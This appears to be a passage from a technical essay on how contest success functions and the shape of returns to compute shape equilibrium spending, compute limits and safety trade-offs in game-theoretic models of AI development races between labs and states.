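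In the ratio form, spending rV/4 each is no longer an equilibrium once r exceeds 2, because each developer would lose money and would rather spend nothing. But if one spends nothing, the other can win with a token amount, which the first could easily beat. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) shows that in a symmetric equilibrium, each developer then randomizes over infinitely many spending levels, which cluster near zero. *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (Ewerhart, 2024) proves that the two-player contest has only one mixed equilibrium.

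The table gives the three highest spending levels from his numerical solutions, as shares of the prize. The last column is calculated from the full lists of levels and probabilities.

| r | Highest level (probability) | Second level (probability) | Third level (probability) | Chance that the two together spend more than the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 56% (89%) | 7% (9%) | 1% (2%) | 79% |
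| 3 | 60% (79%) | 14% (14%) | 5% (4%) | 63% |
| 5 | 72% (55%) | 36% (20%) | 22% (10%) | 52% |
| 10 | 84% (31%) | 62% (16%) | 48% (12%) | 47% |

A contestant spends either heavily or little. Ewerhart calls the amounts in between halfhearted because they are too small to beat a serious effort by the rival and larger than needed to beat a token one.

At every r above 2, each contestant spends half the prize on average, so their combined spending equals the prize and neither expects a profit. Baye and colleagues proved that average total spending can't exceed the prize in any equilibrium. Economists had worried that it could, because the formula rV/4 for each side's spending gives a total of 150% of the prize when r = 3. In a particular contest, the two sides can still easily spend more than the prize, as the last column shows. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999), in *The incidence of overdissipation*,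 found a 50% chance of this in the two-player all-pay auction, where the higher spender always wins.

In a 1989 experiment by Millner and Pratt, which Baye and colleagues reinterpret, pairs of people competed for a prize of $8. With r = 1, the formula predicts that each will spend $2, and they spent $2.24 on average. With r = 3, it predicts $6, but they spent $3.34 on average, much closer to the $4 that the mixed equilibrium gives when contestants can spend any amount. The experiment allowed only certain amounts, which can lower equilibrium spending. In an extreme case that Baye and colleagues solve, with a prize of 3 and whole-number bids, total spending averages 86% of the prize. The observed total with r = 3 was 84%, though the experiment's allowed amounts were much closer together relative to the prize.

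As luck disappears, both forms approach the all-pay auction. With equal prizes, each contestant then spends a random amount between zero and V, with every amount equally likely. Ewerhart's *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* gives conditions under which every equilibrium of a contest with a little noise has the same profits and average spending as the auction. A modeller who is confident that luck plays a very small part can therefore estimate what the race will cost without knowing the exact contest success function.

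*The n-player Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2024) analyses the difference form with any number of contestants and finds that at most one spends anything when noise is high or intermediate. When noise is low, there are many equilibria in which some contestants randomise their spending and others may not. According to *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025), each contestant then either never spends anything or sometimes spends nearly as much as the second-highest valuation of the prize. Developers with identical prospects can fall into different groups and so make different profits.

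### Unequal prizes

Suppose the first developer values the prize at V1 = 400 and the second at V2 = 100. The condition for each developer is the same as before, but with its own prize:

C1 = V1 p(1 - p) r(C1)

C2 = V2 p(1 - p) r(C2)

In the ratio form, r is the same on both lines, so dividing one by the other gives C1/C2 = V1/V2 = 4. With r = 1, the first developer's chance of winning is 4/5 and p(1 - p) is 0.16. The developers spend 64 and 16, and their expected profits are 256 and 4.

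In the difference form, the two conditions contradict each other. Hirshleifer shows that an extra unit of effort raises either side's chance of winning by the same amount, whatever their current efforts. If that increase is worth exactly one unit of money to the side with the smaller prize, it is worth four units to the other side, which should therefore spend more. A pure equilibrium is possible only if at least one side spends nothing.

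In Hirshleifer's own example, k is 0.04, so 4/k is 100 and the second side has no reason to spend anything. The first side then sets the value of an extra unit equal to its cost:

400 × 0.04 × p(1 - p) = 1

This gives a 0.933 chance of winning, which requires a lead of 65.8 units. The stronger side makes an expected profit of 307, and the weaker side makes 6.7 without spending anything. Hirshleifer calls this one-sided submission. It can't happen in the ratio form, because a contestant facing no opposition would cut its spending towards zero, which would make it worthwhile for the other to start spending again.

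On a power-law curve, the compute ratio C1/C2 is (V1/V2)^(1/(1-β)), with β = -α for the saturating case. If V1 is the larger prize, the compute ratio is therefore larger than the prize ratio V1/V2 when returns rise as a power of compute, and smaller when returns saturate. The table applies this formula to the calibrated curves.

| Returns to compute | Spending of the two developers | First developer's chance |
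|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, r = 1 | 64 and 16 | 80% |
| Linear, k = 0.04 (Hirshleifer) | 65.8 and 0 | 93% |
| Linear, k = 0.01386 (calibrated) | 85 and 0 | 76% |
| Rising power law | 59 and 3.7 | 80% |
| Saturating power law | No pure equilibrium | |

On the rising curve, the second developer comes close to dropping out, but it always buys some compute because the first few units raise skill so steeply. On the saturating curve, the two conditions give spending of 72 and 28. The second developer would lose about 5 on average at those levels, so it would rather drop out, and the first developer would then spend less.

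The same difficulty arises in the ratio form at a lower r than before. The second developer's profit at the candidate solution is V2(1 - p)(1 - pr), which is positive only if pr is below 1. This requires r below 2 for equal developers, and below about 1.19 when one prize is four times the other. Hex's exponent of 1.275 would therefore give a pure equilibrium between equal developers, but not between developers whose prizes differ by a factor of four.

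Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, examines which effects of inequality hold when the noise changes, across a wide family of contests in which both sides face the same kind of noise. If the underdog's prize shrinks, both sides spend less, and if the favourite's prize grows, the gap between their spending widens. In the ratio form, two developers with prizes of 400 each spend 100 each, and reducing the second developer's prize to 100 lowers their spending to 64 and 16. If both prizes are 100, each developer spends 25, and raising the first developer's prize to 400 changes their spending to the same 64 and 16. Kirkegaard warns that the size of these effects still depends on the noise.

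Submission under the difference form requires either a very weak underdog or a very strong favourite. If the second side's prize in Hirshleifer's example rises from 100 to 200, the first side's prize has to be about 3,800 for the second side to be certain to give up. With prizes of 3,000 and 200, the favourite always spends 125, while the underdog spends nothing 98.5% of the time and 169 the rest of the time, which Ewerhart calls insurgency. With prizes of 400 and 200, both sides randomise, which he calls mutual raids or war. The only other possible outcomes in his typology are peace and submission, and each pair of prizes leads to exactly one outcome.

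If there is almost no luck, the all-pay auction gives different results for prizes of 400 and 100. The first developer always spends a random amount up to 100. The second stays out 75% of the time and otherwise spends a random amount up to 100. Average spending is 50 and 12.5, the first developer wins 87.5% of the time, and expected profits are 300 and 0. Compared with the ratio form at r = 1, the first developer spends less and wins more often, because the second is less willing to compete.

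### Cheaper compute for everyone

Now let a unit of compute cost c instead of 1. In the condition for equal developers, cC replaces C on the left, so the money that each developer spends is

cC = V r(C)/4

A lower price of compute raises C, and the effect on spending depends on local decisiveness. In the ratio form, r doesn't change, so each developer spends the same amount and gets more compute for it. On the rising curve, more compute makes the contest more decisive, and spending grows in proportion to c^(-β/(1-β)) as the price falls. On the saturating curve, more compute makes the contest less decisive, and spending falls in proportion to c^(α/(1+α)).

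Lowering the price of compute, c, has the same effect on the amount of compute bought as raising the prize, because dividing payoffs by c leaves only the ratio of the prize to c. With a prize of 200, halving the price leads to the same amounts of compute as doubling the prize to 400.

| Returns to compute | Compute each, full price | Compute each, half price | Money each, full price | Money each, half price |
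|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear | 0 | 92 on average | 0 | 46 on average |
| Rising power law | 35 | 140 | 35 | 70 |
| Saturating power law | 56 | 89 | 56 | 44 |

Equal developers always have even odds of winning, so cheaper compute affects them only by changing how much they spend. On the rising curve, halving the price reduces each developer's expected profit from 65 to 30. On the saturating curve it raises profit from 44 to 56, and on the logarithmic curve profit stays at 50. With linear returns, the developers did not race before the price fell, and each kept a profit of 100. That profit falls to 54 once compute is cheap enough for them to race.

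Ewerhart reaches the same conclusion about weapons. If both sides' costs fall, peace can turn into mutual raids, because the prize at which peace breaks down falls in proportion to those costs. If luck matters more, k falls and that prize rises.

Algorithmic progress that both developers share works like a price cut, because each dollar buys more effective compute. At the low end of the earlier estimates, effective compute per dollar triples in a year. Dollar spending then stays the same under logarithmic returns, triples on the rising curve and falls by 31% on the saturating curve. These figures assume the prize is unchanged. If better AI also makes winning more valuable, spending rises under logarithmic returns too, and may rise on the saturating curve.

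The price of compute also affects whether a pure equilibrium exists. On the rising curve with a prize of 200, the pure equilibrium disappears once the price falls below about 0.37. On the saturating curve, a price cut can create a pure equilibrium but can't remove one.

If only one developer gets cheaper compute, the results for unequal prizes apply. A developer that pays a quarter of its rival's price buys as much compute as it would if both paid the rival's price and its own prize were four times as large. With a prize of 100 for both and the ratio form at r = 1, the developers buy 64 and 16 units, and each spends 16. The developer with cheaper compute has an 80% chance of winning. If both paid the same price, each would spend 25. With Hirshleifer's k of 0.04, the developer with cheaper compute spends 16.5 and its rival spends nothing.

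Levine and Mattozzi prove that a contestant whose costs are a fixed fraction of its rival's keeps a larger share of its prize as profit than the rival does, in any equilibrium that isn't peaceful. A cost advantage that varies with scale guarantees less. In one of their examples, a contestant has lower costs at every level of effort but is certain to lose. Its first unit of effort is free, but further units are expensive. Its rival's extra units are cheaper over the relevant range, so the rival builds an unbeatable lead.

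### Limits on compute

An agreement to limit compute could cut both developers' budgets by the same percentage or by the same amount. Suppose one developer has 200 units of compute and the other has 100. The table compares halving both budgets with taking 50 units from each.

| Returns to compute | Leader's chance, no cut (200 and 100) | Both halved (100 and 50) | Both lose 50 units (150 and 50) |
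|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Linear | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Rising power law | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Saturating power law | 62% | 67% | 73% |

On every curve, the leader has better odds under the equal absolute cut than under the proportional one, because the absolute cut removes a larger share of its rival's compute. A proportional cut has the opposite effect of the proportional growth described earlier, so it is neutral only under logarithmic returns and helps the leader only on the saturating curve. Two developers who disagree about the shape of returns could therefore disagree about whether a proportional cut is neutral.

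Cutting both budgets can change the odds, and it also saves both developers money. In the equilibrium with spending of 64 and 16 under the ratio form, profits are 256 and 4. Halving both budgets keeps the odds at 4 to 1 and raises profits to 288 and 12. Cutting each budget by 8 instead raises profits to 294 and 4.5. Both developers gain from either cut, but the bigger spender prefers the cut of 8 and the smaller spender prefers halving.

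The developers would also be tempted to cheat. With budgets halved to 32 and 8, the leader would do best to buy 49 units if the follower complied, and the follower would do best to buy 25 if the leader complied. The agreement therefore needs a way to detect and punish violations, even though both sides prefer it to an unrestricted race.

A ceiling on each developer's compute works differently, because a developer below the ceiling can still respond. In the same ratio-form race, a ceiling of 50 units binds only the leader, cutting its spending from 64 to 50. The follower responds by raising its spending from 16 to about 21, so total spending falls by only 9 units, from 80 to 71. The leader's chance of winning drops from 80% to 71%, and its profit falls from 256 to 233, while the follower's profit rises from 4 to 9. With linear returns and the calibrated k, the follower still spends nothing,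 and the leader's chance falls from 76% to 67%.

If the developers are equal, a limit on spending below the equilibrium level benefits both. With a prize of 400 and r = 1, a limit of 50 units cuts each developer's spending from 100 to 50, leaves the odds even and raises each one's profit from 100 to 150.

### Rising costs

These results all assume that every unit of compute costs the same. If costs are convex, so that each unit costs more than the last, a pure equilibrium can exist where there was none. Hirshleifer proves that under the difference form the two sides cannot spend unequal positive amounts in equilibrium, but he notes that the proof depends on a constant cost per unit. If the side that spends more also pays more for its next unit, both sides' conditions for optimal spending can hold at once.

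Convex costs are equivalent to constant costs with a different skill curve. As Ewerhart observes, we can treat contestants as choosing how much money to spend instead of how much compute to buy. If the cost of C units of compute is proportional to C^θ, with θ above 1, then compute is proportional to spending to the power 1/θ, and we can substitute this into each skill curve.

- **Logarithmic returns:** strength grows as money to the power r/θ, so the contest keeps the ratio form with a lower exponent. A pure equilibrium between equal developers exists for r up to 2θ.
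- **Linear returns:** skill grows as money to the power 1/θ, which is a rising power law.
- **Rising power-law returns:** the exponent falls from β to β/θ.

With quadratic costs (θ = 2), a ratio-form contest with r = 3 behaves like one with r = 1.5 and linear costs. It has a pure equilibrium in which each developer spends 37.5% of the prize.

The equilibrium under the linear curve changes more. Suppose C units cost C²/100, so 100 units still cost 100. With the calibrated k and a prize of 400, each developer buys 69 units at a total cost of 48, instead of randomising between zero and 161 units. This pure equilibrium exists for prizes up to about 1,570. A developer that must outbid other buyers for scarce chips or electricity may face costs like these, whereas bulk discounts would have the opposite effect.

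Quadratic costs also rule out Hirshleifer's peaceful equilibrium, in which neither developer spends anything. The first units of compute cost almost nothing, so both developers buy some no matter how small the prize is.

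## What AI race models assume about the contest

In most formal models of AI races, developers can cause a disaster, whereas those in the previous section could only lose money. A developer can improve its chance of winning by taking less care, but an accident hurts everyone. These models define decisiveness in terms of capability or time, not compute, so comparing them with scaling evidence requires a skill curve.

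### Races without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c - s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 - e to the others, where e is the teams' enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

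*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes capability as how quickly a team could develop the technology without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Compute is one of those resources.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is the enmity between the teams. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams with an enmity of 1.

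| Highest possible capability, µ | Disaster risk, no capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk falls as µ rises, because differences in ability then outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

Only the ranking of scores decides the winner, but the shape of returns still matters because the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose a twofold lead in compute is worth 0.5 units of capability and enmity is 1, so the leader's safety is 50%. If both teams double their compute, the leader's safety stays at 50% under logarithmic returns, rises to 100% under linear returns, rises to 71% under a rising power law with β = 0.5, and falls to 35% under a saturating power law with α = 0.5.

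Researchers still use the rule that the highest score wins. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each company advances by 1 if it develops safely in a round and by 1.5 if it doesn't. From the fifth round on, the race has a one in five chance of ending after each round, and whoever has advanced furthest wins the prize. The random ending doesn't help a company that always develops safely against a rival that never does, because the safe company is behind after every round.

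### Decisiveness as a parameter

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. Two states compete, and a state's performance is again its capability minus its safety level. If the states perform at k1 and k2, the first wins with probability

exp(m k1) / (exp(m k1) + exp(m k2))

This is Hirshleifer's difference form, applied to performance instead of effort. The parameter m is decisiveness, and Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

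More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know only their own capability, or nobody's, risk rises with decisiveness (m) unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher when luck plays no part in who wins than when luck alone determines the winner.

The reason is easiest to see for two states that know they are equal. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a state's chance of winning by m/4 times that amount. Winning instead of losing is worth es, but the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

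s = 2/(em)

or full safety if em is 2 or less. With an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is zero at m = 2, 50% at m = 4 and 80% at m = 10.

Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness about capabilities is dangerous. When capabilities become public, states may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety to win. If m is high, close races are so dangerous that public information is worse than private information. As m falls, states in close races quickly become more careful, and public information becomes safer. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at m = 6.

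The historical evidence offered on decisiveness is suggestive at best. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping its work secret. But it had also entered the war, which raised both enmity and the value of winning, so the effect of decisiveness can't be isolated from this episode.

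*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form to study a moratorium on superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(-Δ/σ)), so 1/σ corresponds to m. Each state either pauses, with full safety, or races, with 85% safety. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's log-odds of winning by 0.15/σ. Unlike the earlier models, this one allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of the prize.

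If the winner takes everything, a state whose rival pauses will also pause when the cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the prize, is at least

(1 - p) × (1 - exp(-0.15/σ)) / 0.15 - 1

where p is its chance of winning if both pause. For equal states, this is 1.6 at σ = 0.1 and 0.76 at σ = 0.2. A state that expects its rival to race needs a much higher cost before it will pause, 8.9 and 2.2 respectively. More luck therefore makes a moratorium easier to sustain.

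A clear leader can respond in the opposite way. With a lead of 0.15, the leader matches a pause however little harm a catastrophe would do when σ is 0.1, but only if the harm is at least 0.13 when σ is 0.2. When luck matters more, the leader has more reason to race because its lead is less secure. The laggard's threshold still falls, from 3.2 to 1.4, so a mutual pause remains easier to reach.

### Contests over time

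Other models include time in the contest success function. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's technology, x, is the time it has spent in the race. While either firm continues, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at the rate λ0 exp(κt), where κ is the growth rate of the danger.

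In their first example, a score contest, the first firm earns a share

exp(γx1) / (exp(γx1) + exp(γx2))

of a prize that grows with its own technology at a rate g. (They call this rate β.) This is the difference form again, with time as the effort. When the firms are level, continuing for an instant raises a firm's profits at the rate g + γ/2, where g comes from the growing prize and γ/2 from the larger share. A firm whose rival had just stopped would continue only until the disaster rate reached this figure, which happens at

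(1/κ) × ln((g + γ/2)/λ0)

If the firms can immediately see each other stop, no equilibrium goes beyond this ceiling. The model also has a floor, the time at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The table uses parameter values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's figures (g = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ0 = 0.2).

| γ | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
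| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |

As γ rises and the contest becomes more decisive, the ceiling rises but the floor eventually falls, because a firm far ahead in a very decisive contest already has almost the whole market. Greater decisiveness therefore raises the worst possible risk, but not necessarily the risk in every equilibrium. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, both firms race to the ceiling when γ is moderate. Once γ exceeds about 1.8, they stop at different times, both before reaching the ceiling.

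*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. This choice determines when each lab completes takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that completes takeoff at date T has strength exp(-kT), with k = 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 2.5.

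| Contest between three labs | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed doesn't affect the prize (k = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. Gan took the baseline's 18 months and 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose k so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. If the baseline risk is 25% instead, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 91%. Both figures are lower if the labs first take full account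 of the danger their own research creates.

### From capability and time to compute

These models use the difference form, or its limit without luck, but this does not commit them to linear returns to compute. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the odds of winning between two states with equal safety are exp(m(c1 - c2)), where c is capability. If capability is logarithmic in compute, c = a + b ln C, the odds become

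exp(mb(ln C1 - ln C2)) = (C1/C2)^(mb)

This is Tullock's ratio form with r = mb. Linear returns would keep the difference form, and either power law would give a different form from both. The choice of unit for capability therefore implies an assumption about returns. Roussel and colleagues, for example, define the capability gap to include computing power, research progress and GDP. Their contest has the ratio form in compute if the gap is a difference in logarithms, and the difference form if the gap is a difference in raw amounts.

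| Model | What determines the odds | Decisiveness | Condition for a ratio form in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability minus safety | Infinite | None: the highest score always wins |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capability minus safety | m | Capability is logarithmic in compute |
| Roussel and colleagues | Capability gap, adjusted for racing | 1/σ | Capability is logarithmic in compute |
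| Fudenberg and Koh | Time spent in the race | γ | Compute grows exponentially |
| Gan | Arrival date | 0.075 per month | Arrival date falls with the logarithm of compute |

The translation helps judge whether a value such as m = 6 is realistic. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, full safety reduces a developer's capability by one unit. Suppose dropping every precaution helps a developer as much as multiplying its compute by L. Then b ln L = 1, so m = r ln L. With r = 0.6, about the Starpilot value, and L = 10, m is only 1.4. For m to reach 6, L would have to be about 22,000. With r = 4.5, the earlier value for a long series of matches, L would have to be only 3.8.

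The exponents from single matches therefore suggest that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy, but a long contest in which luck averages out could reverse that conclusion. Where the conclusion reverses also depends on enmity and the spread of capabilities. None of these models estimates L, which matters as much here as r.

Fudenberg and Koh's example needs a path for compute over time. Suppose each firm's compute grows exponentially while it races, C(t) = C0 exp(nt). Then t = ln(C/C0)/n, and

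exp(γt) = (C/C0)^(γ/n)

Market shares follow the ratio form with r = γ/n. With time in years and γ = 1, r is 0.91 if effective compute triples every year and 0.24 if it grows 60-fold every year. These growth rates are the two ends of the range for algorithmic progress given earlier. So for the same γ, a proportional lead in compute can matter almost four times as much in one contest as in another.

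For any other skill curve, local decisiveness changes as compute grows, so n × r(C) takes the place of γ. In the Box-Cox family, r(C) grows as C^β, and the rate at which continuing raises a level firm's profits becomes

g + (γ0/2) × exp(βnt)

where γ0 is the value of γ at the start. The ceiling is the time when the disaster rate catches up with this figure. The next table keeps the earlier parameters, sets γ0 to 1 and lets compute triple every year.

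| Returns to compute | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Saturating power law (β = -0.5) | 2.1 years | 48% |
| Mildly saturating (β = -0.05) | 3.2 years | 73% |
| Logarithmic | 3.5 years | 78% |
| Mildly rising (β = 0.05) | 3.8 years | 83% |
| Rising power law (β = 0.5) | None | |
| Linear | None | |

A small departure from logarithmic returns moves the ceiling by only a few months. The scaling data can't rule out such departures, so it is reassuring that they make little difference here. A large departure can remove the ceiling altogether. The danger grows at the rate κ and the gain from a larger market share at βn, so if βn is greater than κ, the danger never catches up. With these numbers, this happens when β is above 0.36. The firms might still stop, but the argument that they must do so by a certain date no longer works. (With linear returns, the example also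 breaks one of the theorem's conditions early in the race, when pulling ahead makes further progress more attractive.)

In Gan's model, a lab that spends 50% of its compute on research takes 18 months, while one that spends 25% takes 22.1 months. The 4.1-month lead gives the first lab odds of 1.36 to 1, or a 58% chance of winning, against the second alone. Returns saturate mildly as spending rises, with local decisiveness falling from near 0.65 at very low spending to 0.42 at 50% and 0.37 at 95%.

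These values are close to those from most of the game experiments, even though Gan chose k to reproduce an assumed racing speed. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the exponents from the experiments describe matches between agents, while Gan's describes a contest for commercial leadership.

### Which conclusions depend on the shape

In the models with a safety score, precautions reduce capability by a fixed amount. If they use up compute instead, the shape of returns to compute also affects races between equally matched competitors.

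Suppose two developers each have C units of compute and put a share z of it into safety. The winner avoids disaster with probability z, and the payoffs are the same as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Moving a little compute from capability to safety lowers a developer's log-odds by r/(1 - z) times the share moved. Balancing this loss against the lower risk of disaster gives

z = 2/(2 + er)

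where r is local decisiveness at the amount of compute left for capability. The table gives the risk of disaster, 1 - z, for an enmity of 1 and the four curves calibrated earlier, on which 100 units beat 50 two times in three.

| Compute of each developer | Logarithmic | Linear | Rising power law | Saturating power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0% | 22% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 86% | 59% | 22% |
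| 10,000 | 33% | 99% | 84% | 11% |

The saturating curve is the most dangerous at 100 units and the linear one the safest, but this order is reversed at 10,000 units. A cap on both developers' compute would therefore reduce risk if returns were linear or rose as a power of compute, have no effect if they were logarithmic, and increase risk if they saturated. This assumes that a given share of compute provides the same safety at every scale. If more powerful systems are harder to make safe, risk grows faster, or falls more slowly, in every column.

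Shared growth can have the opposite effect when one developer is ahead and safety reduces capability by a fixed amount. In the earlier example with a twofold lead and linear returns, the race became safer as compute grew because the leader got far enough ahead to adopt full safety and keep its lead. Steeper returns give equal rivals more reason to cut safety, but they can also make a leader impossible to catch. Predicting how more compute will affect risk therefore requires knowing how close the race is and how much safety reduces capability.

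Market size, like the shape of returns, can change the sign of this effect. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms also divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market exceeds a critical size.

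Even with a different shape, greater decisiveness (a higher r) always reduces safety for equal developers at a given scale, and so does greater enmity (e). The two appear only as the product er, so halving enmity offsets a doubling of decisiveness. One way to lower enmity is a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under such a clause, developers pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. Bova and colleagues add one to Armstrong and colleagues' model. If all the developers valued the donations as highly as their own success, a pledge of half the profits would halve effective enmity.

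### Thresholds and market shares

A contest success function may be the wrong tool for an AI race, because nobody compares the systems on a fixed day and declares a winner. The prize might go to the first developer to reach a critical capability, or there might be no single winner and developers might hold shares of a market for years.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the first to deploy AGI takes nearly everything. In the model, a catastrophe hurts both sides whoever causes it, so its cost cancels out when a player compares deploying first with deploying second, and a worse catastrophe doesn't delay deployment. This contradicts Roussel and colleagues, who find that a high enough cost leads states to pause. The disagreement comes more from what a player expects its rival to do than from the contest success function. Tan's players are already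 in a race and expect the rival to deploy if they don't, whereas the states in Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model can choose to pause together.

Emery-Xu and colleagues defend using a contest success function by arguing that research involves luck, so a weaker team may make the discovery first. They cite Baye and Hoppe, who showed that innovation races can be equivalent to contests. But that result yields Tullock's formula with research effort as the input. It supports a logistic function of performance only if performance is logarithmic in effort.

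Gan answers that the function gives a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize rather than of arriving first. Arriving first helps, but customers can switch to a later model. This fits a software market reasonably well, but it fits a race for a decisive military advantage less closely.

Even if there is a threshold, the shape of returns matters. Suppose the threshold requires C* units of compute, both developers' compute grows exponentially at rate n, and the leader always has L times as much as the other. The leader then reaches the threshold (ln L)/n earlier, however high it is. If each unit of head-start time multiplies the leader's odds of winning by exp(k), those odds are L^(k/n), which is the ratio form with r = k/n. Gan's k and a doubling of compute every six months give r = 0.65.

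Suppose instead that each developer performs a constant C operations per month and crosses the threshold when its total reaches C*. This takes C*/C months, so the developer's strength is exp(-kC*/C), a saturating power law with α = 1. A threshold race can therefore have either shape, depending on how the developers' compute grows.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously, so the contest function divides the market between them. Their general bounds don't require a contest function, only the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits. In another of their examples, better technology lowers production costs and the firms compete on how much to produce. Once costs are close to zero, further progress adds little profit, so the incentive to continue weakens, much as it does under saturating returns. A modeller with good data on profits could estimate this incentive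 without estimating any firm's chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited to a single round that ends when one state succeeds, whereas a real loser might go on to build its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly address this in an extension where the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer.
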